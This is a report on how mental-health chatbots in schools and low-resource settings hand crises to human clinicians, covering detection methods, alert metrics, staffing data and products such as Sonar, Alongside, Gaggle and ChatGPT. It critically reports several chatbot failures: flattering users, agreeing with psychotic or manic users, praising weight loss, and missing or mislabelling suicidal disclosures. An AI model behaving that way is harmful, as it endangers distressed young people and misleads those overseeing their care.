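# Escalation from mental health chatbots to human clinicians in schools and other low-resource settings

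## What escalation from a chatbot to a clinician involves

Escalation is the process of handing a serious conversation with a mental health chatbot to a human. It starts when software detects that a person may be in danger and ends when someone with the training and duty to help has taken responsibility for that person. Some schools and health services let people talk to a chatbot about their troubles only if this process works.

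Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes to her school's chatbot at 9 p.m. that she does not want to be alive. The school is closed, her parents are downstairs, and no one has read her message. Someone must learn of it and act that night.

Brittani Phillips, a school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, had a similar experience. Her district provides a chatbot for students to use outside school hours. The education news site EdSurge reported that an alert labelled "severe" about an eighth grader reached her phone at around 7 p.m. one spring evening. Phillips spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to find out what was going on and how vulnerable he was, and she also called the police. The next school year, he made a point of greeting her in the hall. Nearly all the work in this case came after the alert. This is one counsellor's account, though, and nobody can know how the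 night would have gone without the alert.

### The five links

The steps in escalation are to detect, notify, acknowledge, make contact and take over care. Detecting means recognising from the girl's text that the conversation needs a person. Notifying means sending an alert to a particular person, whom this report calls the responsible clinician and who may be a counsellor, therapist or other trained person. Acknowledging means that the clinician confirms she has seen the alert and will act on it. Designers can easily forget this step because the task feels finished once the message is delivered, but at that point the server has a record only of sending it. If the counsellor is asleep, only the lack of an acknowledgement can prompt the system to try somebody else.

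Making contact means reaching the girl or an adult in the same house. Taking over care means a human works out how much danger she is in, decides what happens tonight and tomorrow, and stays responsible for her until another professional agrees to take over.

Each step depends on the one before it, so doing one step well cannot make up for a failure at another. A detector that never misses a case does not help a student whose counsellor has switched off her phone. A counsellor who answers within two minutes may still be unable to reach the parents because the number on file is out of date. A student who has a kind conversation on Friday night but gets no follow-up may be no safer on Monday.

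If each of the five links worked nine times out of ten, and failures were independent, the whole chain would work 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 times in 100. If a school then bought a detector that worked 99 times in 100, the total would rise only to about 65. These numbers are invented, and real failures are probably not independent, since the hours when a counsellor is off duty are also the hours when parents sleep and clinics close.

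A break late in the chain does further harm because the student believes she has told somebody, and nobody has responded. Students do pay attention to whether anyone responds. Phillips told EdSurge that middle schoolers, usually boys, sometimes type false claims of abuse into the chatbot to see whether she will follow up.

### The basic terms

A disclosure is a statement that reveals a risk such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or an eating disorder. It can be direct, like the girl's sentence, or indirect, as when a student remarks that her family would manage better without her. Software handles direct disclosures better. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to five large language models, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, and scored the safety of the replies. Several models handled explicit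 disclosures reliably, but all five did poorly on indirect or ambiguous signals. The models received each message without the earlier conversation that a school's chatbot would normally have, so the test may be somewhat harder than the task is in practice.

Some disclosures are not emergencies but still need a person's attention. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues use "mental health crisis" for acute states that may call for urgent help, and distinguish it from a disorder, which clinicians diagnose from a pattern of symptoms over time. A student who describes months of skipped meals may not be in crisis in that sense, but she should not be left to a chatbot. The paper's six categories of crisis are suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. The list has no separate category for eating disorders or abuse by another person, so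 a school that used it would have to add them.

Passive suicidal ideation is the wish to be dead, while active suicidal ideation is the thought of killing oneself, with or without a plan. Taken literally, the girl's sentence expresses passive ideation, but she may also have active thoughts that she didn't write down, so someone has to ask her.

Screening is a short test that picks out people who may be at risk. In a risk assessment, a clinician examines more fully how great the risk is, including whether the person has a plan and access to the means, what has happened before, and who is at home. A chatbot's detector only screens, however fluent the chatbot is. In Putnam County, the assessment began when Phillips questioned the mother.

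A handover transfers both the conversation and the responsibility for care from the chatbot to a human. In a warm handover, the chatbot stays in contact with the student until the human has taken over. A cheaper alternative is to only display a helpline number. The student then has to make the call herself, which she may never do, and the school does not find out whether she called.

Three measures describe how well a system raises alerts. The table shows 100 invented conversations, ten of which need a human. In most real services, the share of conversations that need a human would be much smaller.

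| | Needs a human | Does not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| System stays silent | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations need a human, and the system raises an alert for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90. Sensitivity is the share of conversations needing a human that trigger an alert, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other conversations that don't trigger one, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The counsellor therefore receives more false alerts than true ones, even though the system is right about 90% of the conversations that don't need a human. The share of false alerts rises as serious conversations become rarer.

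The counsellor sees the 17 alerts but not the two conversations the system missed. After a few weeks she will have a fair idea how many alerts are false, and her school can calculate the positive predictive value from a simple log. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to read a sample of the conversations that did not trigger an alert, which takes staff time and raises privacy questions.

By February, Phillips had counted 19 severe alerts that school year from 393 active users, with several alerts coming from the same students. In her experience, some alerts are pranks, but she can only find that out by investigating them. The count does not measure how many students wrote something serious without setting off an alert.

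### Why schools and health services consider such systems

American public schools had one counsellor for every 372 students in 2024–25, according to *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025*, which the American School Counselor Association (ASCA) compiles from federal data. ASCA recommends one for every 250. State ratios ranged from 172 students per counsellor in Vermont to 570 in Arizona, and Phillips's state, Florida, had 425. ASCA (2026) put the national figure at 371 in a press release and called it the lowest since the association began tracking ratios in 1986.

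The average combines very different ratios for older and younger students. In the 35 states that report the two groups separately, high schools had an estimated 195 to 224 students per counsellor, while elementary and middle schools had 571 to 694. Phillips, who supports around 360 middle schoolers, has fewer students than that range would suggest. Counsellors also spend part of their time on academic progress and career planning, not only on students in distress.

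Phillips says the chatbot puts out what she calls "small fires", such as breakups, which frees her for students who are close to crisis. The maker quotes a starting price of about $10 per student per year. The average American counsellor has 372 students, so covering them all would cost about $3,700 a year, a small fraction of the cost of a second counsellor. That price does not include the counsellor's work in the evenings. Sarah Caliboso-Soto, a clinical social worker at the University of Southern California, accepts AI as a "first line of defense" for schools short of money, but she told EdSurge that schools should watch whether students then spend less time with trained humans. If they do, the chatbot has replaced some of the care it was meant to make time for.

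Many young people have begun to ask chatbots for help without waiting for a school to offer one. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 survey, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it. The survey had 1,009 respondents, enough for a national estimate but too few for reliable estimates of small subgroups. About 92% of the users found the advice at least somewhat helpful, which the researchers think may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people.

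Some of these young people have also received ordinary care. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), the journal article behind RAND's announcement, found that those who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot this way.

Other surveys give very different figures. In a survey of some 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that 58% used AI for schoolwork and "a similar number" used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health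 support* (Sandle, 2026) reported that nearly 3% of the adolescents in one study in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

The surveys covered different countries and ages, and respondents probably interpreted the questions differently. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether a chemistry test will lower his grades has used it while stressed, but he might not call that mental health support. A district that wants to estimate how many conversations to expect would do better to survey its own students than to rely on any of these figures.

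The JED survey also found that students who use AI when distressed report more past suicidal thoughts and attempts than other students. Kayla Anderson, who directs the foundation's research, told Chatterjee, a reporter for the American public radio network NPR, that the data cannot show whether chatbots contribute to poor mental health or whether students already in distress seek them out. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects both, and her preliminary data suggest that middle schoolers who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time. The direction of cause makes little difference to planning escalation, because a chatbot that invites distressed students to write will receive messages from students at raised risk either way. It matters a great deal when deciding whether to offer the chatbot at all, since a service that makes its users lonelier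 would add to the need it is meant to meet.

In poorer countries there may be hardly any clinicians to notify. The World Health Organization (WHO) surveyed governments for WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025) and found these medians for specialised mental health staff:

| Country income group | Workers for adults, per 100,000 people | Workers for children and adolescents, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
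| Low | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 2.14 |
| High | 67.2 | 4.56 |

The figure for child and adolescent mental health workers in low-income countries is equivalent to one worker for every two million people of all ages. Median government spending on mental health was four US cents per person a year in low-income countries and almost 66 dollars in high-income ones.

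The table understates how many people could answer an alert, because WHO did not count general nurses and doctors. WHO also warns that governments may have missed some private staff. But general care offers little psychological treatment. Among the lower-middle-income countries that responded, none reported that more than three-quarters of its primary care centres provided it.

The staff shortage is the reason to want a chatbot, but it may also cause the later steps of escalation to fail, because acknowledging an alert, making contact and taking over care all require staff. Spending more on software can increase the number of chatbot conversations, but it doesn't add staff to respond to them.

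### How supervision differs from a consumer app and from scanning software

A student could type the same sentence into ChatGPT and get an equally kind reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that general chatbots are not designed or regulated as therapeutic tools, even when people use them that way. In a supervised deployment, named people see alerts or conversations and have a duty to respond. A consumer app may show a helpline number, but usually nobody is responsible for finding out whether the student is safe.

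Supervision does not make the model better at interpreting an indirect disclosure, and calling a chatbot "supervised" guarantees little by itself. A parent or head teacher can test the claim by asking who is on duty tonight and who gets the alert if that person does not answer.

Schools also use software that scans students' searches, messages and documents for signs of danger. A student flagged by this software was not asking anyone for help, and the software cannot ask her what she meant. A student who writes to a chatbot has chosen to tell it something, and if the school has been honest with her, she knows that an adult may find out. Phillips, for example, tells her students that the chats are confidential until they can't be.

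What happens after an alert may also differ. Phillips says that other monitoring tools in her district steered students towards discipline rather than help. She is only one counsellor, and she likes the product she uses. The two kinds of software are also less distinct than her account suggests. EdSurge describes her chatbot platform, Alongside, as "an automated student monitoring system", and the severe alert that spring evening also led to a call to the police.

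## Choosing how closely people supervise the chatbot

A student who writes at 9 p.m. that she does not want to be alive may reach a person within minutes, within hours or not at all, depending on how her school chose to supervise the chatbot. Four arrangements are common. In the first, a person writes to the student and AI only suggests the wording. In the second, a chatbot talks to her and alerts school staff if it detects a risk. In the third, a chatbot talks to her while the vendor's staff stand ready to step in. In the fourth, a chatbot gives her a helpline number and may also notify a parent or friend, but no clinician takes part.

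| Arrangement | When a human first knows | Staff time | Who reads her words | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human sends every message | When a coach reads the message | A few minutes for every conversation | The vendor's coaches read everything | A busy coach approves a poor suggestion |
| Chatbot with alerts to school staff | When someone at the school opens the alert | None for most conversations, hours for a serious one | School staff read part of a flagged conversation | The software misses or mislabels a disclosure, or nobody opens the alert |
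| Chatbot with the vendor's reviewers | When a reviewer opens the chat | Falls mostly on the vendor | The vendor's reviewers read flagged chats, or all of them | Reviewers have too many chats, or cannot reach anyone near the student |
| Chatbot with a helpline number or a notice | After the company's review, or never | None for the school | Company reviewers read flagged chats, and the contact reads none | Nobody with training takes responsibility for her |

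Much of the public evidence on the first two arrangements comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a test of five apps. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's healthy use of technology, ran the test with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab.

### A human sends every message

Sonar sells a texting service called Sonny to school districts and clinics. Its coaches are responsible for every message a student receives. Software summarises past conversations for the coaches, suggests replies, flags possible danger and helps decide who needs a clinician.

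Common Sense Media's full assessment describes Sonar's coaches as paraprofessionals, not therapists, although its press release, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, credits the safer apps with using "licensed human professionals". The coaches hold at least a first degree in psychology, social work or a similar field and train for 40 to 60 hours before they start. Licensed clinicians monitor the conversations and take over the harder ones.

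The delay can be short. When researchers simulated crises involving disordered eating and psychosis, a Sonar employee phoned the test account's emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Meanwhile, the coach kept texting the "student" and told them about the call. If no contact answers, Sonar's protocol is to notify local authorities. Because a person decides whom to phone, they can avoid calling a parent who may be the source of the danger.

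All this depends on a coach being on shift. Jargon (2025) reported in *School Counselors Not Available?* that students could use Sonny only from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. Eastern time, with six people covering the shifts. Sonar's *24/7 chat-based mental health support*, a set of company slides, describes contractors working around the clock. Sonar told Common Sense Media that 77% of its young users write late at night or early in the morning, so a district should confirm the current hours in its contract.

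Sonar told Common Sense Media that each coach handles an average of roughly 15 active conversations an hour, rising to 30 or more after school and on weekday evenings. That leaves an average of four minutes per conversation, and two or less at the busiest times. Many of those conversations are idle at any moment, so a coach can spend longer on a student who needs it, but she would have to divide her attention if two students were in crisis in the same hour. Students may not realise that they share a coach with others. A 17-year-old user told Jargon that in Sonny she had someone "who's only focused on me".

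Human attention also costs more. Sonar charged districts $20,000 to $30,000 a year in early 2025, when about 4,500 students in nine districts had access. If those prices were typical, districts paid about $40 to $60 per student, at least four times the starting price of the chatbot that Brittani Phillips's district uses.

Students lose much of their privacy, because an adult at the company sees everything they write, including messages about exams and friends. The school sees much less. Sonar's chief executive, Drew Barvir, told Jargon that staff disclose what students write only in cases of self-harm or violence, and that schools otherwise get totals by type of concern. If students share their social media handles, Sonar's software can also monitor their posts for signs of trouble.

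### The chatbot talks and school staff receive alerts

The platform in Phillips's district, Alongside, serves students in grades 4 to 12 at about 200 schools. Students talk to a chatbot named Kiwi. When a conversation suggests a student is at risk, the chatbot asks the student a fixed set of questions and the platform alerts counsellors and administrators. If the disclosure is severe, the counsellor gets a text message with a link to the details.

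Common Sense Media published the end of one such exchange. The chatbot told the student that the counsellor would see her answers to the questions but not the earlier chat. It asked whether she wanted to add a message, and it stayed in the conversation afterwards.

This keeps ordinary conversations, such as one about a breakup, private from adults at school. Alongside's own staff review flagged chats, and they check quality on conversations with the names removed. But a serious disclosure goes to someone the student will see at school the next day, and some students may mind that more than having a stranger read everything. The counsellor also sees only the student's answers, not the conversation that led to them, so a student who opened up to the chatbot and then played down the problem in her answers may look safer than she is.

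The price is low because most conversations take no staff time, but a severe alert can take a counsellor's whole evening. A school with nobody on call at night may not learn of a disclosure until morning, so it should either pay someone to answer alerts at night or choose a service whose own staff will.

Alongside also closes the chat after 60 messages in three hours and refers the student to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, or to 911. This limit discourages students from relying on the chatbot, but a student who reaches it while distressed at night gets only those two phone numbers from the chatbot.

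### The vendor's own staff step in

Gaggle, a company known for software that scans students' school accounts, now offers a chatbot called ReachOut AI for students aged 8 to 18. The public descriptions of how people supervise it are Gaggle's own, and they differ. Gaggle wrote in its announcement that its crisis counsellors get involved when a chat signals a possible safety concern, but it claims on the product page that trained crisis counsellors oversee all chats in real time.

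Counsellors who follow every chat may catch a disclosure that the software missed, but a stranger then reads everything, as at Sonar. Following every chat would also be expensive. Gaggle's *ReachOut Real-Time Student Support* reports that student conversations on the company's human-staffed support line last 24 minutes on average. A counsellor who followed such chats one at a time could cover two or three an hour. If she watched twenty at once, each would get little more than a minute of her attention. A district should ask how many chats each counsellor watches at once.

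Critics have raised the same concern about Gaggle's scanning product. *Beyond the Classroom*, a commentary from a Northwestern University law journal, reports doubts about low-paid contract reviewers who must process hundreds of incidents an hour. A reviewer who handles 200 an hour has 18 seconds for each. No public evidence shows that ReachOut AI's counsellors work at that pace.

Gaggle's announcement includes an invented conversation in which a student writes that she could disappear and nobody would notice for days. The sample reply expresses sympathy and asks what has made her feel unseen. It does not ask whether she is thinking about suicide, and Gaggle does not say whether such a message would bring in a counsellor. Gaggle also promises an "anonymous" space, yet the reply addresses the student by name. Counsellors will need to know who a student is to send help to her house.

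Having the vendor's staff respond first relieves school staff of that job at night. But the responder has probably never met the student and still has to reach an adult who can get to her.

### A helpline number, or a notice to a parent or friend

Many students will use a general chatbot whatever their school buys. ChatGPT shows helpline numbers in a crisis, and OpenAI has added two kinds of alerts that go to people the user knows.

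OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager can link their accounts. If software detects signs of serious self-harm risk, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case and may notify the parent by text, email or push notification. The parent gets links to support resources but no access to the chat. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

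The second is for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option that lets a user name one adult as a contact, who must accept the role within a week. Before notifying the contact, ChatGPT warns the user and encourages her to reach out to the contact herself. A human reviews every case, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the option exists only on personal accounts, so a university that gives its students ChatGPT accounts should not rely on it.

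Meta introduced similar alerts for its chatbot, Meta AI, in July 2026. Good Morning America reported that a person reviews each flagged conversation before Meta alerts a parent, and that the alerts were first available in four countries to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company notifies the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

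These notices protect privacy fairly well and use no school staff. However, the person who receives one may be asleep, may not know what to say or, in a case of abuse, may be causing the distress. OpenAI's reviewers can decide that a notice is warranted, but they do not take over the student's care. When parental controls launched, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* said the company was still working out when to call the police if a life was in danger and no parent could be reached.

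A test published in October 2026 suggests that the notices may also fail to arrive. Common Sense Media's researchers posed as teenagers in crisis on ChatGPT for Teens, the mode OpenAI introduced last summer for users under 18, and linked the accounts to "parents". Tom Siegel, who directs the organization's Youth AI Safety Institute, said the notices "hardly triggered at all" (Chatterjee, 2026, *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work*). The researchers' 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* adds that ChatGPT gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, but failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should.

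OpenAI disputes the method, especially for parental notices, and says the test does not reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The researchers also tested matters such as sexual role-play, for which OpenAI promises no notice, so the count of two alerts in 450 prompts does not measure sensitivity. Even so, a school should not assume that ChatGPT will notify a parent.

### The assessment by Common Sense Media and Stanford

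In the assessment published in May 2026, Common Sense Media compared apps made specifically for mental health, which it tested from 15 January to 29 April. Five researchers and evaluators posed as users aged 8 to 15 and had over 3,100 exchanges with the apps. The conversations covered 13 conditions, including depression, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm and suicidal ideation. Some testers disclosed a problem in one message, others revealed it gradually, and some disclosed it and then took it back. Psychiatrists at the Brainstorm Lab reviewed all the transcripts.

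Two of the five apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores around the end of testing, so the published ratings cover only the other three. Sonar was rated "minimal" risk, Alongside "low" and Wysa's consumer app "unacceptable". Wysa is a self-help chatbot with more than 6 million users, according to the company. It is open to users aged 13 and over but does not ask their age.

Wysa repeatedly failed to connect related signs. A tester told it that vomiting made her feel better and later mentioned red marks on her knuckles, which self-induced vomiting can cause. Wysa asked how she felt about the changes in her running and eating. It started its crisis procedure only after a tester named a laxative, and in one conversation it praised weight loss after a series of such signs.

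Users could also easily leave Wysa's crisis procedure. After a statement about suicide or self-harm, the app offered a list of options that included "You misunderstood". A tester who chose it went straight back to ordinary conversation, and the app kept no record of what she had written. A frightened thirteen-year-old may deny what she has just admitted, so a clinician would ask again.

Alongside did better, but the researchers found two serious faults. It did not consistently alert schools about eating disorders, and it labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal ideation "Risk Level: None" on the screen that counsellors and administrators use. Staff could still see the disclosure, but a counsellor sorting through a long list might reasonably leave it until last.

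Common Sense Media's summary says that for both Sonar and Alongside, a person phoned the guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes, but its detailed account gives that time only for Sonar. For Alongside, the detailed account says that someone followed up with the guardian and the school for all three test accounts, and began a mandated report (the legally required report of suspected harm to a child) in the most serious case.

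Elsa Friis of Alongside told Prothero (2026), in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*, that the company had already implemented the recommendations, including a better procedure for eating disorders, and was still making the app easier for younger students to understand. Alongside had also told Common Sense Media that it now sends statements about purging or unsafe weight loss to the school immediately, without waiting for its own staff to review them, but Common Sense Media had not confirmed the change. Sonar did not reply before the article appeared.

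Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, objected that the researchers had tested a free self-help tool for adults rather than the product Wysa sells to schools. She said the company had fixed the retrieval of safety plans, which the app had lost during testing, and she rejected any description of Wysa as unsafe. Her objection is fair for schools, since the assessment gives no evidence about the institutional product, but weaker for the consumer app, because Wysa's terms allow thirteen-year-olds to use it. A Wysa spokesperson told Prothero that, depending on the service purchased, a school can receive an alert when a student clicks through to call a crisis line or does something similar. A school considering Wysa should ask what happens when a student discloses something serious without clicking on anything.

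The assessment has other limits. The researchers used one test account per app, and three for Alongside, so they could not measure how often each app fails. They presumably arranged for someone to answer the phone as the guardian, so nobody tested what happens when the number is out of date or the parent is asleep. They also did not study whether any real student became safer. The separate outcome study of Alongside found little lasting benefit. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, although it says companies have no influence on the results.

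The ratings also partly assume that supervision is better, because one of the eight principles behind them is having a human in the loop. A supervised app scores better on that principle whether or not supervision helps anyone. The transcripts are stronger evidence. They show that the chatbots in both kinds of product miss warning signs, and that school products at least give a person some chance to notice them. But they are not enough to determine whether Sonar's students are safer than Alongside's.

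### Automation bias and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to approve a machine's suggestions without judging them independently. It is a particular danger at Sonar because the coach is the main safeguard. If the girl writes that her family would manage better without her, the software might suggest a kind reply about family arguments. A coach who reads her message carefully will probably see the problem, but one who has thirty conversations open and has approved hundreds of good suggestions that week may glance at the reply and send it. The girl would then believe that a person had considered her message, when in practice she had been talking to a chatbot.

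Common Sense Media raised automation bias as a risk but did not report observing it. It recommends training coaches in common AI errors, rewarding them for catching mistakes, and reviewing the logs. Automation bias can also lead a school counsellor to trust a "Risk Level: None" label beside a disclosure.

A vendor could easily count how often coaches send suggestions unchanged, but a rate of 95% might mean either that the suggestions are good or that nobody is reading them. To find out, the vendor could plant bad suggestions and count how many the coaches approve. A planted suggestion might congratulate a student on rapid weight loss, or accept "just kidding" after a statement about suicide. The vendor must use simulated students in these tests so that no planted reply reaches a real student. It should mix the test conversations in with real ones during a normal shift, because people read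 more carefully when they know they are being tested. The vendor could tell coaches that it runs such tests without telling them when.

Some coaches would miss a disclosure even without a bad suggestion, so the test needs a comparison with coaches who write their own replies. In a made-up example, coaches who write their own replies overlook the danger in 4 of 50 simulated conversations, and coaches who see a bad suggestion overlook it in 12 of 50. The suggestions would then account for about 8 of the 12 failures. The vendor should repeat the comparison at different workloads, and with both new and experienced coaches, because coaches' judgement may weaken over time.

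A small test can make supervision look more reliable than it is. If coaches approve none of 50 planted suggestions, their true approval rate for such suggestions could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted suggestions with no approvals.

The vendor should also test how often coaches ask about suicide when the software fails to flag a danger. A coach who has come to rely on the flags may relax when none appears, and she has no bad suggestion to reject. This may be the more important test, because language models handle indirect disclosures worst. Sonar already runs weekly safety tests with its coaches, according to Common Sense Media, so it could add both kinds of case to them, and a district could ask for the results before signing a contract.

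## Detecting that a conversation needs a person

Unless people read every message, software has to choose which conversations a person will see. Most students write to a school's chatbot about exams, friends and breakups. The software has to find the few urgent conversations, often from a handful of short messages, and preferably while the student is still in the chat.

### What the system must detect

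Researchers have studied how to detect suicidal thoughts more than any other risk. A service for young people also has to detect self-harm, abuse, threats of violence, eating disorders, psychosis and mania. A student who plainly asks for a human should get one, no matter how low her estimated risk is.

A detector built only for suicide will miss many conversations that need a person. Many people who injure themselves have no wish to die, which clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury. A child who discloses abuse may write only about what somebody else does, and the school needs to know that the danger is abuse before it calls the child's home. Eating disorders tend to appear in scattered remarks about food, exercise and weight. Wysa failed to connect signs like these in Common Sense Media's test.

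Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, such as a fixed belief that strangers are sending coded messages. Mania is a period of extreme energy and confidence with little need for sleep. A detector trained on despair would not flag a message from a manic student who writes that she slept two hours, feels wonderful and has worked out how to fix the whole school.

A chatbot can make psychosis or mania worse by agreeing with the user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine general chatbots and users with various psychological vulnerabilities. The chatbots behaved worst, and their replies deteriorated fastest, when the simulated user was psychotic or manic. The simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of them. Even so,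 a detector should check the chatbot's replies as well as the student's messages, since a long run of agreement may be a warning sign.

The tests described below concentrate on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. None of them measured how reliably a system detects a request for a human, although a vendor could check this in an afternoon by trying fifty phrasings.

### Five methods of detection

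| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Answers to set questions | A score | The student gets worse after she fills it in |
| Keyword filter | One message | A match or no match | It misses indirect statements and reacts to figures of speech |
| Trained classifier | One message, sometimes with those before it | A probability of risk | It misses wording unlike its training examples |
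| Language model reading the transcript | The whole conversation | A label for each kind of risk | It may label the same text differently on another run |
| Direct safety question | The student's answer | Yes, no or unclear | The chatbot never asks, or the student denies the risk |

The best-known questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression. The student says how often each symptom has bothered her over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. Item 9 is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

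Software should treat item 9 separately from the total. A student who answers 3 to item 9 and 0 to everything else has a total of 3, which is in the lowest band of severity, so a system that checks only the total would miss her. For this reason, services commonly send any answer above 0 on item 9 to a person. The answer alone can't distinguish a wish to be dead from self-harm or a plan for suicide, so the person has to ask. A student who answers 0 may also feel very different a few days later.

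A keyword filter compares each message with a list of words and phrases. It is cheap and can run on an old phone without an internet connection, which helps clinics with little money, and anyone can check which phrase triggered an alert. But it would flag a student who writes that his homework makes him want to die, and miss one who writes that her family would manage better without her. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. Some teenagers type "kms" to mean "kill myself", but it can also mean kilometres. A longer list catches more disclosures but also produces more false alerts.

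A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labelled as risky or not, then gives each new message a probability of being risky. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the American company Supportiv built for its anonymous group chats. Experts labelled thousands of chat messages, concentrating on those the model classified least confidently, and the company retrained the model on its mistakes. The classifier has 125 million parameters, which is tiny for a current language model, so running it on every message takes little computing power. It can recognise phrases that nobody thought to put on a list, but it may fail on ways of speaking that were rare in its training data.

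A large language model can instead read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago developed one such system, ASTRA. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it on 100 conversations written by clinicians. ASTRA sends the transcript to GPT-5-Chat with definitions of eight kinds of risky or inappropriate behaviour, four by the user and four by the chatbot, and the model answers yes or no for each.

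ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm, including the subtle ones, and raised no false alarms for that category. There were only about twenty such conversations, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. It detected only 74% of the cases in which a chatbot encouraged thoughts of self-harm or responded badly to them. A school that wants to monitor its chatbot's replies should therefore separately test how well the monitoring tool detects bad ones.

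Finally, developers can instruct the chatbot to respond to any hint of danger by asking in plain words whether the user is thinking about killing themselves. Without such an instruction, general chatbots often don't ask. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three general chatbots talk to simulated users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. In half of the 90 conversations, according to an automated judge, the chatbot failed to check properly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

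The wording "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" encourages a student to answer no. If a student answers no after a worrying message, the alert should still go out, with both the message and the denial in it.

### Scoring a message, a running conversation or a finished one

A detector can score each message by itself, rescore the whole conversation after every message, or score the conversation once it ends. The choice matters most when the student never states the danger outright.

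Suppose a girl sends her school's chatbot four messages in one evening. Suppose also that 1 in 100 students who write on a given evening is in danger, and that each of her messages is four times as common among students in danger as among the others. The table shows the risk that a perfectly calibrated detector would estimate.

| What she writes | Innocent explanation | Risk from this message alone | Risk from the conversation so far |
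|---|---|---|---|
| She has given her guitar to her cousin | She no longer plays | 4% | 4% |
| She feels calm for the first time in weeks | She is getting better | 4% | 14% |
| She won't bother revising for Monday's test | She dislikes the subject | 4% | 39% |
| She asks whether little brothers turn out all right in the end | They have had an argument | 4% | 72% |

At the start, the odds that she is in danger are 1 to 99. Each message multiplies them by four, so after the fourth message they are 256 to 99, or 72%. If the system raises an alert above 20%, it raises none all evening when it scores each message separately, because each one reaches only 4%. When it scores the whole conversation so far, it raises an alert at the third message. A clinician would see the same pattern, since giving away possessions, sudden calm and a loss of interest in next week can all be signs that someone is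 preparing to die. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the messages as independent evidence. Real messages overlap in meaning, so the true figure would probably be lower than 72%, but still far above 4%.

A real conversation produced the same difference. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, who had explained a private code of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages because they contained nothing explicit. The chatbot itself recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources, presumably because it could draw on the earlier explanation.

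Scoring the whole conversation so far after each new message takes more computation than scoring only the new message. Over a conversation of 40 messages, the detector has to process 820 messages rather than 40. Developers can reduce the computation by using a small model to reread the conversation and a larger one to check what it flags. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built by the digital health company Sword Health. The small model reads each new message with all the earlier ones and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it flags a risk, GPT-5-chat checks whether the user is exaggerating, describing the past or asking an academic question. If the risk still seems real, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its next reply.

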